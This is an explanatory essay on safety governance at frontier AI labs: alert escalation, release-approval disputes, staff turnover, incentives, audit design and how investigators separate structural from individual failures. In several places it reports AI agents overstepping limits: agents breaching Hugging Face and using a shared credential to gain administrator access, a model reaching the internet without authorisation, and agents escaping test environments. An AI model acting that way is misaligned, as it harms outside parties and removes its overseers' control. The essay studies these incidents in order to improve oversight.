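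The new 30-minute rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the evaluation continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which was impossible because the activity was real. But as OpenAI describes it, the rule covers alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, and this alert came from a cybersecurity tool. The planned severity levels should close that gap, since they will also cover security signals.

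Toyota has long used a similar default in its factories. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the production line stops at a fixed point unless they have solved the problem by then. The worker does not have to prove that the fault is serious enough to justify a stop. A lab can likewise tolerate quite a few unnecessary pauses, because pausing an evaluation wastes some computing time but usually does no lasting damage.

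OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But earlier detection helps only if people respond differently than they did to the alert of 27 June, which came two weeks before the breach.

The announced measures cover three of the four roles well. Severity levels determine whom staff must tell, the list of teams assigns the work, and decision rights settle who can stop it. The measures are vaguer about who is answerable. The Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee have reviewed the changes, but OpenAI has not said that any one person must track repeated minor incidents and check whether they share a cause. Each event before July might have looked minor on its own. In August, much of the protocol was still only planned, and software to end an evaluation when nobody answered an alert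 was still in development.

September was an early test, with mixed results. New safeguards failed to keep OpenAI's latest model off the internet, DT Next reports, and a retrospective review found other cases of unauthorised access that nobody had detected and so nobody could have escalated. Once OpenAI knew, it paused training of its most advanced models. It then announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns, whereas in May one team's observation had no visible effect.

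That is an improvement, though the company was by then under investigation and had strong reasons to be careful. To show whether the 30-minute rule worked, OpenAI would have to publish when each alert arrived, who accepted it and when the activity stopped.

### Disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

Responsibility is harder to assign when two companies share it. In Anthropic's incidents, nobody had clearly taken on the job of checking the partner's test environment. Even a formal body for approving releases can leave gaps, as an older dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft shows. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models, but people have since disputed whether two releases went through it properly.

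In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the safety board's approval. Microsoft first replied that the tests had used no OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some of the tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

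OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the safety board, learned of the missing approval by accident. *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that an employee told a director about it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had raised it. Hagey also describes Altman telling the directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

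Accounts differ on how much this mattered. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the Indian deployment one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Both may be partly right, because directors who learn by chance of a missed approval can lose trust in their chief executive even if the test did no harm.

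The four roles were split among different groups: Microsoft ran the test, OpenAI had built the model, the joint board was supposed to approve it, and OpenAI's directors needed to know if something went wrong. The joint board could refuse only what somebody submitted to it. A technical barrier would have been stronger, such as one that prevented Microsoft from releasing a new model to users until the board had recorded its approval.

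The other dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

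Exame does not name the model. Hagey had earlier told the same story about GPT-4 Turbo. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one. Molo asked an expert on non-profit boards to assume this was true. The expert said a board could not accept such conduct, but he did not know whether it had happened.

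Murati was concerned more generally that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used evidence from Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility during cross-examination. Musk also runs a competing AI company. The jury rejected his suit in May, according to Tabios' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati or whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

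Murati's sworn testimony is good evidence that two senior people gave her different accounts, but weaker evidence of why. Altman could have misunderstood legal advice, for instance by taking a statement that no law required a review to mean that the safety board did not require one. Even if he did, the process was weak, because the chief executive, who had a strong interest in launching, could pass on an exemption by word of mouth, and it took a colleague with access to the top lawyer to question it.

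A written register would have prevented much of the argument. Each new model or major update would get an entry recording whether it needed review, who decided that, and why. Anyone claiming an exemption would have to send the claim directly to the safety board, which could object before the launch. This would take a few minutes per model, though it would not stop a leader willing to ignore the register.

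### When safety leaders leave

Even clearly assigned roles become outdated when people leave. OpenAI lost several senior safety staff in 2026. Axios reported that by mid-August the departures included Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left after less than a year. In February, OpenAI had hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic.

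A departure can affect each role differently. Colleagues may keep doing the daily work, so the vacancy is hardly noticeable. But an acting head may hesitate to stop a launch that the previous head would have stopped, and a new head cannot easily answer for risks that a predecessor accepted in conversation. Warnings may still go to the inbox of someone who has left.

Suppose a serious warning has to pass through four leaders, each of whom stays 18 months on average and needs three months to learn the job. Each is then still learning for a sixth of the time. If their departures are independent, all four know the job only (5/6)⁴, or 48 per cent, of the time. Departures after a scandal tend to cluster, which leaves longer periods without turnover but also some in which nearly everyone is new.

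Turnover does the most damage where people rely on friends to get warnings heard. In September, Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through OpenAI's official programme. DT Next reports that the submission languished until Wardle contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who were all responsive. Wardle might have waited much longer if those friends had left the company.

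A company can reduce the damage from a leader's departure by sending warnings to a role instead of a person, and by naming a temporary replacement with the same authority to stop work on the day the leader leaves. The departing leader should also hand over a list of open warnings and accepted risks. Nobody has measured how well these steps work at a frontier lab. OpenAI has not said that any departure contributed to the missed warnings of May to July, and the dates Axios gives are too vague to show whether one did.

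Departures can also be a symptom of unaddressed safety concerns. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work in August. If he is right, a company that ignores its safety staff will gradually lose the people who know its risks best, and better handover notes will only slow the loss of their knowledge.

### When a single owner makes things worse

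Putting one person in charge of each risk clarifies roles, but it can create a bottleneck if that person must approve every small decision or if a problem arises while they are asleep. Suppose an owner responds to serious alerts within 30 minutes 90 per cent of the time. With 20 such alerts a year, an average of two get no timely response. Adding an equally reliable deputy whose absences are independent of the owner's reduces that to an average of one every five years.

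The bottleneck matters most when the owner's permission is needed to stop something. A lab can avoid this by letting anyone on call stop a test while allowing only the owner or the deputy to restart it. A mistaken stop then causes some delay, and someone who knows the test's history decides whether to restart it. An unnecessary stop does more harm when millions of people are using the product, so it makes sense to give fewer people the power to stop it and keep at least one of them on duty at all times.

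A single owner can also become a scapegoat, especially when a company makes someone answerable for a risk but gives them no authority, staff or information to control it. This leaves the on-call responders of 27 June exposed. Their decision is the most specific one in OpenAI's account, so outsiders can easily blame them, although deciding whether they were at fault requires a separate test. Employees told the New York Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. Yet a company-wide commitment to keep launch dates may limit what a security chief can do.

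Naming an owner may also make everyone else less likely to report a problem, just as Darley and Latané's students were less likely to report an emergency when they believed others were listening. A lab should therefore keep everyone responsible for reporting a problem, even when one person is responsible for resolving it.

The best protection for an owner is a written record of what they asked for and who refused it. If a head of monitoring requests more staff before a round of tests and an executive declines, the executive shares responsibility for what the monitors miss. The two OpenAI employees who emailed their concerns created a small record of this kind, which reporters could read months later.

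## Incentives and independent checks

An executive who refuses a request for more reviewers may be responding sensibly to how the company judges results. Launches are visible, while careful review mostly prevents harm that nobody then sees. Pay, budgets and even safety rules can favour the visible work.

### When an employer can measure only one task

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when one person has several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. In the simplest version there are two:

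pay = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here a is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results of two tasks, shipping and careful review, and b₁ and b₂ are the rewards per unit of each. If the employer has no usable measure of review, b₂ is in effect zero. Effort on the two tasks is also interchangeable in the model, so an hour of either is equally tiring.

Suppose an engineer is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary. Beyond that, the price she puts on her time rises by $4 with each extra hour, so she will work up to 45 hours for $20 an hour. An hour of shipping is worth $100 to the company, and each of the first ten hours of review prevents $200 of expected damage. Without a bonus, she has no reason to prefer either task and divides her week as her manager asks.

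| Bonus per hour of shipping | Shipping | Review | Value to the company before bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 hours | 10 hours | $5,000 |
| $1 | 40.25 hours | None | $4,025 |
| $20 | 45 hours | None | $4,500 |

With the $20 bonus, measured output rises by half while the value of her work falls by a tenth. Even a $1 bonus is enough to make her stop reviewing, because she loses nothing by moving an hour from review to shipping and gains a dollar.

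One remedy is to weaken the reward for shipping, in this example to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff respond strongly to bonuses. The other is to separate the jobs, so that one engineer ships and earns a bonus while another only reviews, for a fixed salary. Most frontier developers already keep testers apart from model builders, but this helps less if the testers' promotions or company shares also depend on launches.

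The model assumes that the engineer cares only about money and free time, which is clearly wrong for people like the practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study who worked on fairness in their spare time. Suppose she privately values each necessary hour of review at $15. With a $10 bonus, she still does her ten hours of review and adds two and a half hours of shipping, which raises the value of her work to $5,250. With a $20 bonus, she still stops reviewing, because the bonus is more than the $15 she places on an hour of review.

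A company with conscientious staff can safely offer moderate rewards for shipping, including promotion and praise, but not unlimited ones. Promoting people for shipping may also change who is in charge over time, because those least troubled by skipping review will tend to be promoted.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Putting safety and product work in separate teams moves the choice between safety and revenue up to whoever divides the budget. A safety team with no bonus for shipping still needs computing power that a product team could use to earn money.

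In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to that July. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Several people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests.

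Altman replied to Leike's post, agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and saying it was committed to doing it. In August 2024, after US senators had asked about the promise, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This differed from what many people had understood the promise to be, because work on the safety of current products could count towards the 20 per cent.

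Fortune's sources were anonymous. Leike's statement supports their account of a shortage but includes no figure. The original wording of the promise also left room for disagreement. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power and promises 20 of them over four years, delivered at five a year. If it uses 50 units in the first year and 500 in the fourth, it keeps its promise even though the safety team's share falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Without a yearly schedule, managers can also postpone delivery whenever a product needs the chips.

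There appears to be no public figure for the share of computing power that OpenAI or Anthropic gives to safety work in 2026. Anthropic's staff transfers in April and November show that it was willing to move people, but staffing is only part of a budget. GovAI, a research centre, suggested in its review of Anthropic's policy that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a commitment would be easy to check if Anthropic specified the amount for each quarter and which work counted.

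### When a finding would force a pause

A safety rule can create a bad incentive. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put the safeguards for a capability threshold in place. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

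A finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky expected little public benefit from it. He describes heavy pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove its cause.

Karnofsky was defending a change he had led, but his account fits the incentives. The pressure could also affect decisions that all look reasonable, especially when results are ambiguous.

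Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and each round of tests has an 80 per cent chance of showing it. If the company accepts a reassuring result at once but repeats the tests after an alarming one, it will declare the threshold crossed only when both rounds show it. If the rounds are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Rechecking only the alarming results therefore raises the risk of missing the danger from 20 to 36 per cent, even though each decision to double-check a costly finding is defensible. A company can avoid this by fixing the number of rounds beforehand, or by rechecking reassuring results just as often.

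### Risk reports without automatic consequences

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy reduced the pressure by separating the assessment from its consequences. No finding in a Risk Report automatically stops a release, and Anthropic says the goals in its published roadmap are not hard commitments. The most demanding security standard, meant to stop theft by states, became an industry-wide recommendation.

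Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. But it dropped an intermediate threshold, which a model would have reached once it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Under the old policy, Anthropic would then have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

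Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI considered three things Anthropic could have done when the promise became too burdensome. It could have paused and fallen behind, used the footnote, or openly dropped the promise and explained why. Using the footnote would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own models added little danger. GovAI preferred that the company drop the promise openly, although its first reaction to the new policy had been rather negative.

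In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objected that the policy no longer contained a gate before deployment: "You can just release things." He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety but also decides whether that argument is strong. He worried that the company would stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, and so might not consider pausing even when that was the right choice. But he accepted that a report is more likely to be honest and complete if it cannot block anything.

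The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have to approve the relevant releases, so "no gate" is a little too strong. However, there is no longer a stated condition under which they must refuse. An employee can object that a release is too risky, but can no longer point to a rule that it would break.

Karnofsky's side of the argument needs several things to be true:

- the pressure was strong enough to distort findings, or soon would have been;
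- Anthropic would not have kept to a long pause, or a pause by one company would have done little good;
- an honest report still changes what the company does, for example because leaders dislike embarrassment and performance reviews reflect missed goals.

Zvi's position holds only if the old promise constrained Anthropic despite the footnote and the company's freedom to rewrite the policy. It also assumes that a pause by one company would reduce the danger, and that assessors could be protected from pressure in some other way.

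Anthropic's later conduct supports both sides. It removed the promise before it had forced a pause, which suggests that the company would not have kept it, as Karnofsky's argument requires. That is also a reason to trust the replacement less. In August and November the company delayed work that its policy did not require it to delay, so leaders can stop without a rule. But those delays followed serious incidents, and the rule was meant for cases in which a test gave the only warning.

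The weakest part of the case for version 3 is the claim that reports will change decisions, because nobody has yet published an example of a report that stopped a release its authors' superiors wanted. The case is strongest in its diagnosis that a company should not ask people for an impartial finding when they know that one answer would halt its business. The company could also address that problem by keeping the halt as a consequence and having a checker it does not control make the finding.

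### What developers promise about oversight

Few developers promise much independent checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for the highest possible standard. One researcher first assessed the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The study then weighted the criteria by importance.

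The median score for risk governance was 20 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 49 per cent, followed by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, at 38 and OpenAI at 35. Google DeepMind scored 12. The study also gives a "peer ceiling" of 75 per cent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best policy any of the twelve had on each criterion.

| Part of risk governance | Result across the twelve policies |
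|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | Ten scored 50% or more |
| Executive risk officer | Eight scored 0%; Anthropic scored 75% |
| Internal audit | Seven scored 0%, including OpenAI and Meta; Microsoft led with 50% |
| External audit or review | G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50% |

Most policies describe how the company will decide, but few provide for anyone to check that it did so properly. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap exists because companies have not adopted known practices, since banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Methods for measuring the danger of an AI model, by contrast, may not exist yet.

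The scores measure what companies wrote down, so they do not reflect how good a company's auditors are or whether it keeps its promises. Scoring also involves judgement, and other ratings, unlike this one, put Google DeepMind above Meta. The researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped to write G42's policy. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 49 per cent does not apply to version 3. The peer ceiling is useful evidence that each practice is something a company can promise, but weaker evidence that one company could carry them all out.

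### Checks inside the company

Many large companies have an internal audit department that examines how other departments manage risk and reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, places it in the "three lines" model that professional auditors use. The first line builds and runs the product and manages its risks day to day. The second line consists of risk specialists who advise and challenge the first. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the first two work.

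At a frontier lab, an internal auditor could compare the tests a team planned with those it finished, or count how long alerts waited before someone accepted them. Auditors on the company's own staff can read internal messages without the confidentiality disputes that arise with outsiders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors can provide assurance that goes beyond evaluations of individual models. It also says that hiring auditors from outside makes them more independent but exposes more secrets, and that frequent audits stay relevant but take more of everyone's time.

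Schuett recognises that senior managers can capture an internal audit department, for example by controlling its budget or its head's career. Auditors can also find only the bad practices they recognise, which is a serious limitation in a field where experts disagree about what good practice is. The case for internal audit is strongest for checking facts about the process, such as whether a required approval exists, and weaker for judging whether a biology test was good.

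### Compliance reviews by outsiders

An outside reviewer can check whether a company follows its own safety policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes this from a review of whether the policy is adequate. A company could pass a compliance review every year with a policy that permits almost anything. Anthropic's policy provides for an annual outside review of its main procedural commitments, but this does not establish whether the procedures keep people safe.

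Such reviews may improve behaviour before they begin, since research in other fields has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers, or they may stay silent because they fear retaliation or expect nothing to change. Homewood and colleagues add that a group can become less honest when all its members share a reward, and a model launch or a rising company valuation could be such a reward. They recommend private interviews, anonymous channels and protection for whistleblowers.

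Vague promises are another obstacle. If a policy says the company "may" consult experts, a reviewer cannot find a breach. But the reviewer can list the clauses that were too vague to check, and the company can rewrite them before the next review.

Choosing a reviewer also involves a compromise. The large accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about frontier AI, while the reverse is true of organisations such as METR. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them, though this would complicate contracts and make it less clear who is responsible for the result.

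A company must also decide what happens if it fails a review. Homewood and colleagues' least demanding option delays no releases, while the more ambitious ones hold back certain releases until the company complies in key areas. The dispute over version 3 concerned the same issue. Staff have a reason to hide problems from a review that can delay a launch, but a review without that power may achieve little. An outside reviewer can resist pressure to hide problems more easily than an employee can, so it makes more sense to attach consequences to the outside reviewer's findings than to those of the company's own assessors.

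### How deep an audit goes

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits, in which auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against outside standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. The proposal has four levels of assurance, with rough cost estimates that the researchers call very uncertain.

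| Level | Main evidence | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely the company's own account | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Direct evidence gathered over months | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access and monitoring over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
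| 4 | Checks designed for a company that may try to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level the peak of current practice, the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They recommended the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It is also the lowest level suited to catching failures caused by unclear ownership and shortened testing, because its auditors could discover that a company had skipped a required step or reported only its favourable results. METR's arrangement with Anthropic, agreed in October, seems closer to the second level than to the first.

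Auditors could settle disputes like the one over the Superalignment team if they saw how a company allocates its computing power. Brundage and colleagues list this among the records auditors may need, but they warn that accounting for all of it is technically hard and that auditors at the lower levels would probably have to trust the company's figures. Checking a specific promise to one team should be easier, because the auditor needs only that team's requests and usage records.

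### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client has a reason to please it, and outside evaluators similarly fear losing access to models. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as an example of auditors giving approval without real scrutiny. Paying auditors the same amount whatever they find does not solve this, because they may still hope for next year's contract.

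Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from each client and had no other income would need at least seven frontier clients to keep each below 15 per cent. METR counts only twelve companies with frontier safety policies, so few specialist auditors could meet that limit. A large accounting firm could meet it easily, but might also sell consulting to the same client.

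A non-profit that refuses fees from Anthropic might still hope for donations from Anthropic employees. Karnofsky noted that many of these employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to review the company.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay for audits instead of the labs. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. The researchers do not recommend one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

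The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

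The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment alone mattered. Rechecking a chimney is also simpler than rechecking a safety judgement, on which two honest auditors may disagree. But much of a compliance review involves facts that a second auditor could easily recheck, such as whether a test took place or who approved a restart.

Illinois is due to require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. A legal duty prevents companies from skipping audits, but the conflict of interest remains wherever a company picks its own auditor. Auditors may also be scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI, and the same people are in demand for testing models.

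### Audits take reviewers' time

The people best able to answer an auditor's questions are often reviewers who are already overloaded. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff must give interviews and find documents, and that lawyers must supervise what the company discloses. The work takes longer when records are scattered across teams.

Suppose an audit of whether reviews are too slow takes two days a month from a reviewer who is already busy for 16 of 20 working days. The reviewer's utilisation rises from 80 to 90 per cent and, based on the earlier table, the average wait for a review grows from 8 days to 18. The wait is even longer if the auditor's questions all arrive in the fortnight before a launch.

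Companies can reduce this load by appointing one person to deal with the auditors, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, and by checking their own compliance first. Schuett stresses coordination between internal and external auditors, which matters more as embedded evaluators, compliance reviewers and regulators begin to ask for the same documents. Good records help most. If companies log and date each approval, alert and cancelled test when it happens, auditors can read the entries without interrupting anyone.

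An audit will still take some of the company's reviewers' time, because an auditor who only reads records will miss whatever staff did not write down. A company that commissions an audit should budget for that time as well as the auditor's fee, and schedule interviews between launches where it can.

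## Telling structural causes from individual failings

When an auditor finds that someone wrongly closed an alert, the company has to decide what to change. The cause may be an individual failing, meaning a lapse, poor judgement or misconduct that a competent, well-meaning person in the same position would probably have avoided. Retraining or replacing the person who closed the alert may then help. Or the cause may be structural, meaning that roles, workload, information, authority or incentives would lead other competent people to fail in the same way. If the company replaces an experienced reviewer for a failure with a structural cause, it loses that person's experience without fixing the problem.

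### Why observers blame the person

In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked university students to read a short essay about Fidel Castro's rule in Cuba and estimate the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). They told some readers that the writer had chosen a side, and others that an instructor had assigned one.

| What readers believed | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
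|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| An instructor assigned it | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

An assigned essay reveals little about its writer's opinions, so the scores in the bottom row should have been nearly equal. Readers allowed for the assignment, but only enough to halve the gap. Another psychologist, Lee Ross, later named this tendency the fundamental attribution error. Part of the remaining gap may be reasonable, since people may argue more convincingly for a view they hold.

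Psychologists later made the wider claim that people explain their own behaviour by their situation and other people's by their character. Bertram Malle tested this in 2006 by combining the results of 173 studies and found an average difference close to zero. The pattern did appear for negative events, which are the subject of nearly all investigations, but it reversed for positive ones. Malle's result does not overturn the essay experiment, which tested something else, but it is a good reason not to assume that people always blame character.

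The records investigators use can add to the bias. A log may show that a reviewer closed an alert at 2.10 in the morning, but not that 40 other alerts were open at the time or that a manager had asked the night shift to stop waking people up.

### The capability trap

Blaming staff can also make their performance worse, which then seems to justify the blame. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this loop in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) and in a more technical paper the following year. They called it a capability trap:

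1. A manager presses for more output, and staff find the time by postponing maintenance and training.
2. Output rises at once, because the postponed work has not yet done any harm.
3. Months later, tools and skills have deteriorated and output falls.
4. The manager remembers that pressure worked and did not see what staff gave up. She concludes that they are slacking again and presses harder.

Suppose a team of five testers works 200 hours a week. They spend 40 hours maintaining their tools, such as by repairing scripts that no longer work with new models. They spend the other 160 hours on tests that take eight hours each, so they finish 20 a week. Before a launch, their manager asks for more tests, and they stop maintaining the tools. Each month after that, the time per test grows by an hour because the testers have to do more of the work by hand.

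| Month without maintenance | Hours per test | Tests per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 |
| 2 | 9 | 22 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 |
| 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 6 | 13 | 15 |

The manager sees output jump by a quarter as soon as she asks for more, then decline. If she orders four hours of overtime from each tester in month 4, output recovers from 18 tests to 20, which seems to prove that the testers had been holding back. Without the overtime, the team has finished about 470 tests by the end of month 6, ten fewer than if it had kept maintaining its tools.

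Getting out of the trap lowers output at first. Suppose that 80 hours of maintenance a week, twice the normal amount, cuts the time each test takes by an hour every month. Output then drops to about nine tests a week in the first month, and the repair takes five months. A manager who judges the team by its weekly output is likely to give up long before then. Anthropic similarly sacrificed output for repairs when it froze its training environments for a month in April, which it could do only because its leaders accepted the delay.

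Repenning and Sterman's 2002 paper was based on two improvement programmes at an American car manufacturer, one that succeeded and one that largely failed. Its case studies and mathematical model are good evidence that the loop can happen, but they do not show how often it does. A manager can check for it by recording maintenance hours alongside output. If maintenance fell a few months before output did, she should suspect the loop before blaming the staff.

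### Defences with holes in them

*Human error: models and management* (2000), an article for doctors by the psychologist James Reason, contrasts two ways of dealing with mistakes. Under the person approach, an organisation blames an error on forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and responds with warnings, retraining or dismissal. Under the system approach, it expects people to make mistakes and examines why its defences did not catch the error.

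James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a reviewer closing the wrong alert. Others are latent conditions that can go unnoticed for years, such as software that lets a reviewer close a serious alert without giving a reason.

If three defences each miss one problem in ten and fail independently, one problem in a thousand gets past all three. If all three depend on the same overloaded reviewer, they tend to fail together, and close to one in ten could get through. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. Many of its research workloads had shared a single credential for the package system, which agents used first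 to post messages and later to gain administrator access. The shared credential was a latent condition because it was dangerous even when nobody made a mistake.

Reason observed that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is involved, so punishing one person does little to stop the next from making a similar mistake. Punishment also discourages staff from reporting mistakes. But Reason did not rule out punishment. He cited work on aircraft maintenance in which investigators judged about 90 per cent of quality lapses blameless, so somebody may have deserved blame for the remaining 10 per cent.

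### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In the cold, rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

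After studying the records in detail, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures. She had started from the idea, shared by many people, that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. But some actions that looked like violations, such as waiving a formal constraint on launches, were steps the rules provided for.

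Vaughan attributed the decision to what she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had found damage to an O-ring as early as 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety and accepted the risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each step followed from the last and had technical arguments behind it, so at no point did anyone feel they were choosing to do something dangerous.

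She also described how information got lost on its way up. Senior officials received short summaries, and the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the argument on the eve of the flight. In NASA's culture, engineers had to support an objection with numbers, which Thiokol's engineers could not fully do. Similarly, OpenAI's testers sensed in 2025 that the GPT-4o update was slightly off but had no measurement to prove it.

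Charles Perrow, a fellow sociologist, thought Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power, since managers had overruled engineers who wanted to wait. Vaughan has strong evidence that managers did not see themselves as breaking the rules, but weaker evidence on how much the schedule affected which technical arguments convinced them. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her structural explanation, because by then different NASA managers had come to accept another kind of damage, from falling foam, as routine.

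At a frontier lab, an agent's escape from a test environment can become routine. If staff patch the hole and nothing bad happens, the escape looks like proof that the process works. A lab can resist this by writing down in advance what number or kind of escapes will stop the tests, so that staff do not judge each escape only against the last.

### Four questions for an investigator

Reason popularised a substitution test that he credited to the aviation specialist Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines a competent colleague in the same position and asks whether that person would have acted differently. Three further questions make the answer depend less on the investigator's imagination.

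| Question | Evidence of a structural cause | Evidence of an individual failing |
|---|---|---|
| Would a competent substitute have done the same? | Most peers make the same choice | Most peers choose differently |
| Does the failure recur across people? | Several people or shifts make the same mistake | One person makes it in different teams and shifts |
| Does it rise with workload? | Mistakes increase in busy weeks | Mistakes are as common in quiet weeks |
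| Did the person have the information, time and authority to act well? | At least one was missing | All three were present, and the person knew it |

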